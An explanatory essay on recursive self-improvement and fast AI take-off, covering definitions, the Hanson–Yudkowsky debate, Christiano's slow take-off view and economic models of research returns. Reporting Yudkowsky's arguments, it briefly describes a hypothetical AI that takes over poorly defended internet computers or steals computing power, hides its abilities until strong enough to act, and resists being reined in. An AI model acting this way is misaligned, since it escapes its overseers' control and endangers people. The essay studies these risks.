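# Anthropic and recursive self-improvement as a route to rapid AI take-off

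## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn. An AI system that can do AI research could build a better AI researcher, which could build a better one still, and the cycle could end in a sudden jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965 and called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained theoretical for decades but now has a practical side. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

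Anthropic develops the Claude AI models and the chatbot of the same name. In June 2026, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) put its value at almost $1 trillion. That month it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The essay describes how Claude has taken over a growing share of the work of developing itself.

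Good's argument combines three separate claims: AI will take over AI research, AI progress will then keep getting faster, and this acceleration will be sudden. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that writers often conflate them. The first claim could be true without the other two, and knowing what AI research consists of helps explain why.

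### How companies make a frontier model

Work on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) starts with ideas, such as a change to the model's architecture, a new source of data or a different way to score answers. AI systems can propose ideas and help rank them to decide which are worth trying. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), in some cases more accurately than human experts.

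Researchers next run small experiments. A full-size training run costs too much to serve as a trial, so they train small models and extrapolate. AI systems can write and debug the code, prepare the datasets, launch the runs and plot the results. These experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

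Pretraining is the long training run in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. AI systems can write some of that data, speed up the code that runs on the chips, and watch for failures. Watching for failures is tricky even for people, who rely on rules of thumb and improvised fixes, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues find little data on how well AI does it. Post-training then makes the raw model useful. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from which attempts succeed. AI systems can build the practice tasks and grade the attempts.

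Before releasing the model, the company tests its capabilities and checks it for dangerous behaviour. AI systems can help by writing test questions and searching the transcripts. The company then deploys the model to customers and to its own staff, who use it to help make the next one.

AI can do some or all of the work of developing AI, and the parts don't have to be automated in a fixed order. Anthropic divides this work into engineering and research, and says that humans' remaining advantage in both is choosing goals.

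Every stage involves two quantities, compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them, or test research ideas. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), combines three annual trends: compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplying these and rounding down gives about tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Each factor is uncertain, and some estimates put algorithmic progress at 6 or even 10 times a year.

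A better algorithm multiplies what existing chips can do, so it has the same effect as adding chips. If the model also needs less compute to run, the same data centre can run more copies of it. If those copies do research, the research workforce grows without new hardware or hires.

### Fast loops and slow ones

AI can feed back into its own development through software or hardware, at very different speeds. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "generation time" for the time one cycle of such a feedback loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists loops with generation times ranging from decades, for a successor to the lithography used to make today's most advanced chips, to months, for a better pretraining method, to seconds, for changes to a scaffold (or harness), the ordinary software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

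Chan, Winter and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, whereas hardware improvements usually take years, since they depend on factories and construction. But a short feedback loop does not necessarily produce large gains. Ord points out that the very short loops affect only a tiny part of what improves AI research, and he expects their gains to run out quickly if everything else stays the same.

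### One term, several meanings

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. The term applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does everything, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains explode, speed up progress by a fixed multiple, or die out. Genewein and colleagues also use the term broadly, and count AI that selects or writes training data for the next model.

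Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Press accounts define it a little more loosely. Scientific American, for example, describes it as building successors "with little human input". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes an intermediate usage, in which *autonomous* recursive self-improvement means that AI does much of the work under limited human direction, and requires anyone who uses the phrase to specify where and how much people remain involved.

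An older usage is stricter in another way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), requires that a system "gets better at getting better", with improvements that become more substantial over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a related idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writings described self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on some task. Yampolskiy's definition has a drawback here because it makes acceleration true by definition, when acceleration is what is in dispute.

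OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes this remark alongside Anthropic's essay. The two companies can agree about the facts and still seem to disagree, because the process has begun under the inclusive meaning of the term but not under the narrow one. Coverage of Anthropic alone can cause the same confusion. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that speeds up AI research and said that Anthropic saw signs of this. Anthropic's essay, which uses the narrow definition, appeared four weeks later.

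The inclusive meaning is the better default because it leaves open how far the process will go. "Full automation of AI research" is then a plainer name for Anthropic's case.

Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoid the term and define four others, including "intelligence explosion", whose meaning varies almost as much. They use it to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan, Winter and colleagues use it to mean years of progress in months or less. An interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describes successors that arrive faster and are better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially. Exponential growth alone would not be new, since effective compute has grown exponentially for a decade.

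| Term and usage | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement (Ord) | AI contributes something to a successor | How much people still do; whether progress speeds up |
| Recursive self-improvement (Yampolskiy) | The system keeps getting better at improving itself | How long each round takes |
| Recursive self-improvement (Anthropic) | AI designs and develops its successor with full autonomy | Whether each successor arrives sooner than the last |
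| Feedback loop (Cunningham and colleagues) | Today's outputs return as tomorrow's inputs | Whether the gains grow or shrink |
| Automatability of research (Cunningham and colleagues) | AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost | Whether companies hand over the work; whether progress speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | Progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs | How steeply, and for how long |
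| Intelligence explosion (Cunningham and colleagues) | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Where a real process would depart from the mathematics |
| Intelligence explosion (Chan, Winter and colleagues) | Years of progress fit into months or less | How long the burst lasts |

### Automation, acceleration and sudden jumps

Feedback loops are common in technology, and most do not cause runaway growth. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Yet the semiconductor industry, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration by asking whether a technology grows faster the more advanced it already is, with outside inputs held fixed. Technology in traditional industries does not speed up in this way.

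A loop can also speed up progress only once. If AI tools double each researcher's output and later tools add nothing more, progress becomes faster but does not keep accelerating. Continued acceleration requires each generation of AI to help more than the last, by enough to offset whatever makes the next discovery harder.

Even full automation of AI research might not lead to an explosion. Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues identify this as the step that can fail. In a company where AI does all the research, every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If the easy improvements come first, though, the larger workforce may still find improvements at a falling rate, and progress fades even without human bottlenecks. The outcome depends on how much improvement each extra unit of research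 effort produces. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using concepts from physics, and ties the shift to explosive progress to a stability boundary that does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

A self-improvement loop can still be harmful if each round brings less progress than the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, the compute of a single frontier developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ now. That increase might produce a large burst of progress before the loop faded. A sudden jump therefore does not strictly need self-sustaining acceleration, though without it the jump would be limited. Its size would depend heavily on whether so many AI researchers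 left enough compute for experiments.

AI progress can accelerate without a sudden jump. If the pace of progress rose by 10% every year, it would take about seven years to double. Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. On this path it would be slow, or "soft", lasting years to decades. A "hard" take-off lasts days to months.

Acceleration can also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, causing "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. They also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at finding algorithmic savings, where results can be measured quickly, but not much better at the broader work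 on which the economy depends. The efficiency figures alone would then look like a take-off, even though most employers would notice little change.

### Hard cases

The definitions are harder to apply to particular machines than they look. Chips that run chip-design software form a feedback loop, but Ord's definition doesn't cover it if people do all the designing, because AI contributes nothing. The definition can apply once AI does some of the design work. Genewein and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind system that has already improved circuits in production chips, though this loop is slow because most of it still runs through factories and human engineers. Yampolskiy counts engineering a faster kind of memory as recursive self-improvement, but not buying more memory. By that rule, a company that spends its AI revenue on more chips is only growing, even though the spending feeds back into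 its next model.

A compiler that compiles itself is almost the opposite case. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run, and an optimising one also makes that program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can optimise its own code. This is self-improvement in a more literal sense than any AI laboratory has achieved, because the program reworks itself without help. Yampolskiy supposes a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and none after a few more rounds. The gains fade because each new compiler runs faster but makes much the same optimisations as the one before, so it is no better at improving compilers.

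Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models that reason at length before they answer are already writing training data for their successors. This counts as recursive self-improvement under the inclusive definition but not under Anthropic's, since people still decide what data to generate and how to train on it. Whether the gains compound depends on whether the successor writes better data than its predecessor did, and whether that data produces a better AI researcher rather than just a higher score in the subjects it covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns more generally that changing one component of a system does not necessarily improve its research ability.

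A model that edits its own scaffolding comes closest to the popular picture of a machine that rewrites itself, and each round of edits can take seconds. It is also one of the less likely routes to a take-off, because the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same while it rearranges its tools. Ord thinks this may bring some improvements but is very unlikely to lead to runaway improvement unless the model itself changes.

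The last case is a weaker model that improves a stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a strong one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and they got much closer to a solution than two human researchers had. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Ord's definition includes this case, but Anthropic's does not. The case bears on what Yampolskiy considered the fundamental open problem of the field, which is whether any system can intentionally invent another more capable than itself. A weak supervisor that improves a strong model is limited evidence that this is possible, because the strong model already had most of its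 ability from pretraining and the supervisor drew it out.

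## Yudkowsky's 2008 argument and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case that recursive self-improvement would end in a sudden jump. He made it in late 2008 in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The idea was already more than forty years old in 2008, though people often date it to that debate.

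### Before 2008

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early building of an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and people would never need to invent anything again. Good's famous passage on this gives no figures for how much better each machine would be than its designer or how long the design would take, and most of the later dispute is about those two quantities.

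Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier discussions by Turing, John von Neumann, Marvin Minsky and several others. In work published after his death, von Neumann suggested that there might be a critical size above which automata could build automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could then become explosive. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put dates on a series of milestones, including a machine that could usefully work on improving itself.

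Yudkowsky had also been writing about the idea for years. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a section on "seed AI", a starting system that people build so that it can improve itself, and Ord cites Yudkowsky's work from that year for the term "recursive self-improvement". A chapter on AI and global risk, which Yudkowsky wrote around 2006, explains the mechanism in simple terms. As an AI gets smarter, it gets better at writing the parts of an AI that do the thinking, so it can rewrite its own. In 2008 he added an argument about how the process would unfold, meant to show why growth would be sudden and not just faster.

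### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Hanson called the sudden jump "FOOM", a word that imitates the sound of an explosion. Yudkowsky used it to mean an increase in capability that would take weeks or hours, where others expected years or decades. The increase would also be local, happening in one AI or one project without the rest of the economy keeping up. The resulting AI could quickly develop technology that would take people decades.

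He spread the argument over several posts, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Nothing that improves things has so far been able to rewrite the process that does the improving. Evolution built brains and brains built science, but science has left brains much as they were.
2. An AI could rewrite that process, because the algorithms it thinks with are software.
3. A process that works on itself should either stall or explode. Steady progress at a human pace would take a coincidence.
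4. Spare computing power and sudden insights would add further jumps.

The claim that recursive self-improvement should either stall or explode doesn't by itself predict an explosion. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to stall if its makers left it alone. They would therefore push it along with their own ideas, without any benefit from recursion, until its improvements were large enough to set off further improvements. Most critics rejected the claim that take-off would be fast, but Hanson mainly rejected the claim that it would be local, meaning confined to a single AI project.

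### Rewriting the process that does the improving

Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any achievement into levels. A chess program, for example, depends on what its programmer knows about chess. That knowledge depends on more general knowledge of how to solve programming problems, which in turn depends on brain circuitry shaped by natural selection. The programmer can learn more about chess or programming but can't redesign the circuitry.

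An AI that writes a chess program is in much the same position. But suppose someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and its own memory uses the old method. To the AI this is another programming problem, but if it finds a better method, it can use that method for its own memory. The improvement then carries over to everything else it does, including its next attempt to improve itself.

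Yudkowsky thought history could not show what would happen once an AI could improve itself. Steady natural selection had improved brains at a roughly constant or slightly rising rate. Human brains, which had hardly changed, had produced knowledge and technology at an exponential rate or a bit faster. In neither case had the product changed what produced it.

Many readers denied that recursive self-improvement was new, writing that humanity had always improved itself and that computers already helped to design the next computers. Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, since many earlier innovations had also widened the range of things people could change, yet growth rates had rarely shifted. Yudkowsky replied that inventing agriculture and rewriting one's own source code are different things, and that people should accept this before arguing about whether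 the two would behave alike. That is reasonable, but it does not show that the difference is large enough to break the pattern of growth rates rarely shifting.

Hanson also argued from history. On 12 November 2008 he described an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set again, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, he wrote, and bursts of mutual improvement do occur, but they usually run out quickly. He said that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

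The nearest real example of UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood in detail what those tools would look like, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that a few key insights are never enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone would bet on a small team of AI minds if nobody would bet on UberTool.

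Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A mouse may make a researcher slightly better at some tasks, but it doesn't design better mice, so each round of improvement still needs about as much human work as the last. The outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Yudkowsky guessed that computers gave their users an advantage of perhaps 10%. Hanson thought this absurdly low for an office worker with modern software. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the gain that people could reinvest in making better tools, which is the right quantity for his argument, though neither of them had measured it.

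The writer Ramez Naam has made a similar objection about companies. A chip maker such as Intel already combines the intelligence of tens of thousands of people with many computers, and it uses its chips to design better ones. It therefore looks like a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, yet it produced decades of steady progress in chips without an intelligence explosion.

A reply to Naam can be drawn from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a fuller treatment written five years after the debate. It points out that the compounding gains from farming, science and computers all came while people had no way to use them to build larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. Intel can hire more engineers and give them better software, but it can't improve their brains. This answers the claim that companies are already self-improving in the sense Yudkowsky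 meant, but an AI might still face the same delays as Intel, because a chip maker's progress also depends on factories and tests, which don't speed up when the engineers think faster.

### Stall or explode

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process applied to itself should "flatline, or FOOM". He illustrated the effect of applying a process to itself with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows in a straight line and reaches $30 after three years, but if the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the growth compounds.

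Yudkowsky's examples of stalling came from software. An optimising compiler that recompiles itself, a case Yampolskiy also used, gains very little. He supposed that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster and that each later pass adds a fifth of the previous gain. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%.

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, got further. It worked by rules of thumb, including rules for changing rules, which it could apply to themselves. It designed fleets for a space war game and became champion without having played a person before. Then its improvements stopped leading to new ones. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that Lenat could not get it to devise good rules for its own use. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it searched almost blindly, with nothing like a human understanding of why a rule worked.

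Yudkowsky used nuclear physics to illustrate the boundary between self-improvement that stalls and self-improvement that explodes. His post of 24 November 2008, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, describes the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The outcome depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, each round of splitting is smaller than the one before, so the neutron count rises to a certain level and stays there. If k is above 1, each round is larger and the count keeps rising.

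Fermi had calculated that the pile would cross this line between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team withdrew the last neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. At each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level, and then he shut the pile down.

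The value of k in that run was 1.0006. At 0.9994, the pile would have multiplied the stray neutrons feeding it by roughly 1,700 and then levelled off. The same arithmetic limits the self-optimising compiler's gains to 25%, because its k is 0.2. Yudkowsky argued that a small, steady change, such as adding one more layer of uranium, can turn a process that levels off into one that doesn't. Someone who watched the neutron count without knowing about k would have expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56.

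He also said the comparison is limited, because a pile repeats the same reaction, while an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. A self-improving AI would have to find a new improvement each time, so its k would vary irregularly and an observer could estimate only a rough average. In 2013 Yudkowsky denied that he was arguing from the analogy at all, and added that an AI, unlike a heap of uranium, might try to push the control rod back out.

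That 2013 report also includes a physical detail that the blog post omits and that bears directly on whether a take-off would be sudden. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a pile come out late, as the products of earlier splits decay. The prompt neutrons alone would have given Fermi's pile a k of 0.9946, which is below 1. The late neutrons raised k above 1 and also slowed the pile's growth. A pile that reached 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. So k determines whether growth continues, and the delay between rounds, which Ord calls the generation time, strongly affects how quickly. A self-improving AI could be past the critical point and still improve slowly if each successor took months to produce.

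Several readers disputed Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement would either stall or explode, with little in between. One pointed out that compound interest, Yudkowsky's own example, can accrue at 1% or 100%, and no particular rate separates slow growth from fast. Another thought real processes contain things that slow them down, so a moderate pace would be less of a coincidence. A third asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month take-off when he had said nobody could do the mathematics of one.

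Yudkowsky answered the third point by saying that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating how small a target the Earth is. He thought the range of paces people would find comfortable was similarly small, and he saw no reason to expect the actual pace to fall within it. He also asked for a plausible example of a brake on self-improvement other than diminishing returns. The brakes he could find in human economies, such as bureaucracy and bad incentives, came from people being foolish or at odds with each other, and he did not expect an AI to keep them.

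The reader's objection about the bond is stronger than Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky gave reasons why the pace of improvement need not stay the same once an AI starts improving itself, but those reasons don't show what the new pace would be. Moderate growth is improbable only if every possible growth rate was about equally likely at the outset, and he didn't argue for that. His case needs evidence about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement produces.

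### His later answer on returns

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky tries to supply that evidence, or at least to describe what it would look like. He asks what happens when a mind uses its gains to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds, and lays out three scenarios, which he describes as points along a spectrum.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step forward. Suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of effort, so that a million units of work produce six units of improvement. If the AI adds those six units to its effort, the resulting 1,000,006 units again produce six, to within a few millionths. Under this assumption, millions of copies of a genius would accomplish only slightly more than one copy.

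In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is just above 1, as it has been for the world economy for many decades. AI gradually takes over intellectual work, no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the total, and growth speeds up everywhere together. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. The label "gradualist" can mislead, because in Hanson's models of an economy with machine workers, the world economy takes between a month and a year to double. He and Yudkowsky both expected enormous change but disagreed about whether one project could leave everyone else behind.

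In the third scenario, the "intelligence explosion" proper, k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains immediately. It rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time the quick gains run out, it is smart enough to find slower ones that people could not.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. The human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build, and it did not need to be a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's. If natural selection, which has no foresight, could produce human intelligence without sharply diminishing returns, he saw no reason for an intelligent designer to face them before reaching that level.

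This is decent evidence against the strictest form of the fizzle, in which each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much effort as the last. It's weaker evidence for an explosion, because it covers one lineage and stops at the human level, while the argument concerns what happens beyond that level. The record may also be a biased sample, since only a species that had reached human-level intelligence could study how smoothly its intelligence evolved (this problem has its own section). Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". He presented the size of the returns as an open problem and doubted that anyone could settle it with Fermi's precision. Two years later, Yampolskiy approached the same problem by surveying the limits that computation places on self-improving software.

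### Christiano and slow take-off

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual change in a 2018 post and debated it at length with Yudkowsky in late 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reconstructs the exchange. Christiano calls take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a slow take-off, but gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

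World output now doubles about every 25 years, a growth rate of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year. A slow take-off in Christiano's sense would therefore still be an economic upheaval, and it counts as slow only because it would come with a warning.

Christiano accepts that AI will help to build better AI and that this will lead to runaway growth, but he disputes that there will be a sudden jump. He argues that before anyone has an AI that is great at self-improvement, someone will have one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre one will speed up research somewhat, so the great one will arrive in a world that is already changing quickly. He thinks the same holds for inventions in general, because whoever can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly less impressive one last year.

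Yudkowsky questioned whether the old regularities would hold. In a partly imaginary dialogue from his 2013 report, he had asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil whether minds running a million times faster than human ones would still take a year and a half to double the density of transistors on a chip. For such minds, the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would pass in about 21 hours. The doubling time in Moore's law reflects how much thought people put into the problem, so a large change in the supply of thought should change it. The blog essay adds the necessary caution that at such speeds other inputs would become the limit. Christiano again answered that minds a million times faster would not arrive until slower ones had.

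Both positions can be true. Yudkowsky's claim about stalling and exploding describes a loop that runs without people, while Christiano describes the years in which people gradually leave the loop. They disagree about how long those years last and how much AI visibly changes the world in the meantime.

Yudkowsky expected little visible change, for two reasons unrelated to AI research. Governments can delay a technology long after it works, and he said AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. An AI that meant harm might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. In either case, the economic statistics would stay flat and then change suddenly. This is a limitation of Christiano's definition, under which the same technical progress can count as slow or fast depending on how soon useful products reach the market. If AI improved enormously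 inside one company while the rest of the economy stayed the same, and economic output then doubled within a year, that would count as fast even if the company's own measurements had risen smoothly.

### Spare hardware and sudden insights

The remaining premise is about jumps that don't come from recursion itself. In early December 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. It could then take over the many poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent a great deal of computing power legally. He guessed that 10,000 times more computing power might make such an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. Even so, each later improvement to its code would run on all the new machines, which could push it past the critical point, as adding uranium can do to a nuclear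 pile.

Yudkowsky also thought that computer hardware had advanced much further than anyone's understanding of how to make computers think. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a processor of the time went through two billion steps a second. When someone found the right program, the hardware to run it very fast might therefore already exist.

Insight was the other source of jumps. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Yudkowsky expected a break in the curve when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He distinguished insights from cascades, in which one advance happens to open the way to the next. Farming, for example, led to trade, debts and written records, and its surpluses supported cities full of specialists. He suspected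 that a similar cascade separated early humans from chimpanzees, with each new mental ability making the next more useful.

Hanson's reply was about who would benefit. In a post of 16 November 2008, he listed factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The lead is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many minor ones, and smaller when rivals can learn from each other or share standards. He wrote that our own form of life seems to have left no trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry spread the gains much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. Hanson wasn't sure he understood that one, but he saw no reason why AIs should build on early wins any more than human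 teams of toolmakers do.

Christiano disputed the chimpanzee comparison. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better at both could go unmade for a very long time. The essay on the exchange compares this to a company that designs wonderful products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales will leap once it does. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time, so they should miss few such simple improvements, and usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability, but he didn't accept that this makes a smooth curve the likely outcome.

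By this stage Yudkowsky's precedents included the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that was suddenly much better at Go than earlier programs. Christiano's were ships, computers, world output and chess programs, which improved at an even rate for decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that, with enough precedents to choose from, someone can support any answer, and notes that Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2013 before returning to the chimpanzee example. That objection is fair, but Christiano's point about evolution seriously weakens the chimpanzee precedent because it explains why that jump happened and why the cause might be missing in AI.

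### What large-scale machine learning changed

The 2008 posts describe an AI that reads, understands and edits its own source code. Large-scale machine learning produced a different kind of system. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and nearly all of the model's ability lies in the weights it acquires in training. Researchers can interpret only a small part of these weights. One reader of the posts had expected something like this. He thought a real AI's working code would be small and already well optimised, and that its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients that it might hardly be able to reorganise. He added that it could still build a better successor, but that the "self" in self-improvement might not work. Another reader replied that this made no difference, because an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it calls the result "itself".

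The second reader was right that the loop doesn't need self-editing, but the first was right about time, which matters more in practice. A program that edits its own code can run the new version within minutes. Today's systems help build their successors by writing code, preparing data and running experiments, but a company then has to pay for a long training run before anyone benefits. Most of the gains therefore arrive late, like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. Such a loop could still pass the critical point, but it would be hard for it to go from ordinary to overwhelming in hours, as Yudkowsky thought possible in 2008. Some quick edits remain, such as a model rewriting the software around it, but Ord expects these to run out soonest.

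The claim that a closed loop must stall or explode remains untested. Progress over the past decade has been fairly steady, which looks like the moderate pace that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. But people were doing most of the work, and according to estimates combined by Genewein and colleagues, more than half of the growth in effective compute came from cheaper chips and larger budgets. Yudkowsky had said that an AI would need this kind of outside help at first, so the steady decade is evidence neither for nor against his claim. Because his argument is compatible with any amount of steady progress before the loop closes, it doesn't help in judging how near that point is.

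Christiano was right that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come first. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, while Anthropic says that people still have the advantage in choosing goals. Yudkowsky expected the decisive moment to be when an AI becomes able to do AI theory, but that moment is harder to identify because current systems can do some parts of a researcher's job and not others. World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's prediction about economic growth is still open.

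An AI looking for more computing power would also find fewer of the best chips idle than Yudkowsky pictured, because frontier developers buy them in enormous quantities and use them. A more efficient model could still free some of those chips immediately.

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of scanned human brains, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain scanning. His account of Engelbart's failure has held up better. Frontier models improve through many separate gains in data, chips, training methods and testing, few of which would count as a great insight on their own. But his argument assumed that such gains need a large community of people spread over many organisations. If one developer could run millions of AI researchers, as Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate, it might have that community inside its own data centres and produce the thousands of small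 insights that Engelbart's team lacked. How far it then pulled ahead would depend a good deal on how quickly its discoveries leaked to rivals. Hanson thought such leaks had kept farming and industry from producing a single winner.

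## When a feedback loop speeds up: returns to research effort

Yudkowsky's argument depended on how much further improvement each improvement brings, which neither he nor Hanson had measured. To study this, economists now usually take a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies and apply it to algorithmic efficiency. The answer then depends mainly on the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1.

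### The model with human researchers

Ord writes Jones's central equation as follows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β describe obstacles to the researchers' progress.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas or have to coordinate with each other. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

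The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year, however advanced the technology is. If β is 0.5, the same team's yearly percentage improvement halves when efficiency quadruples.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

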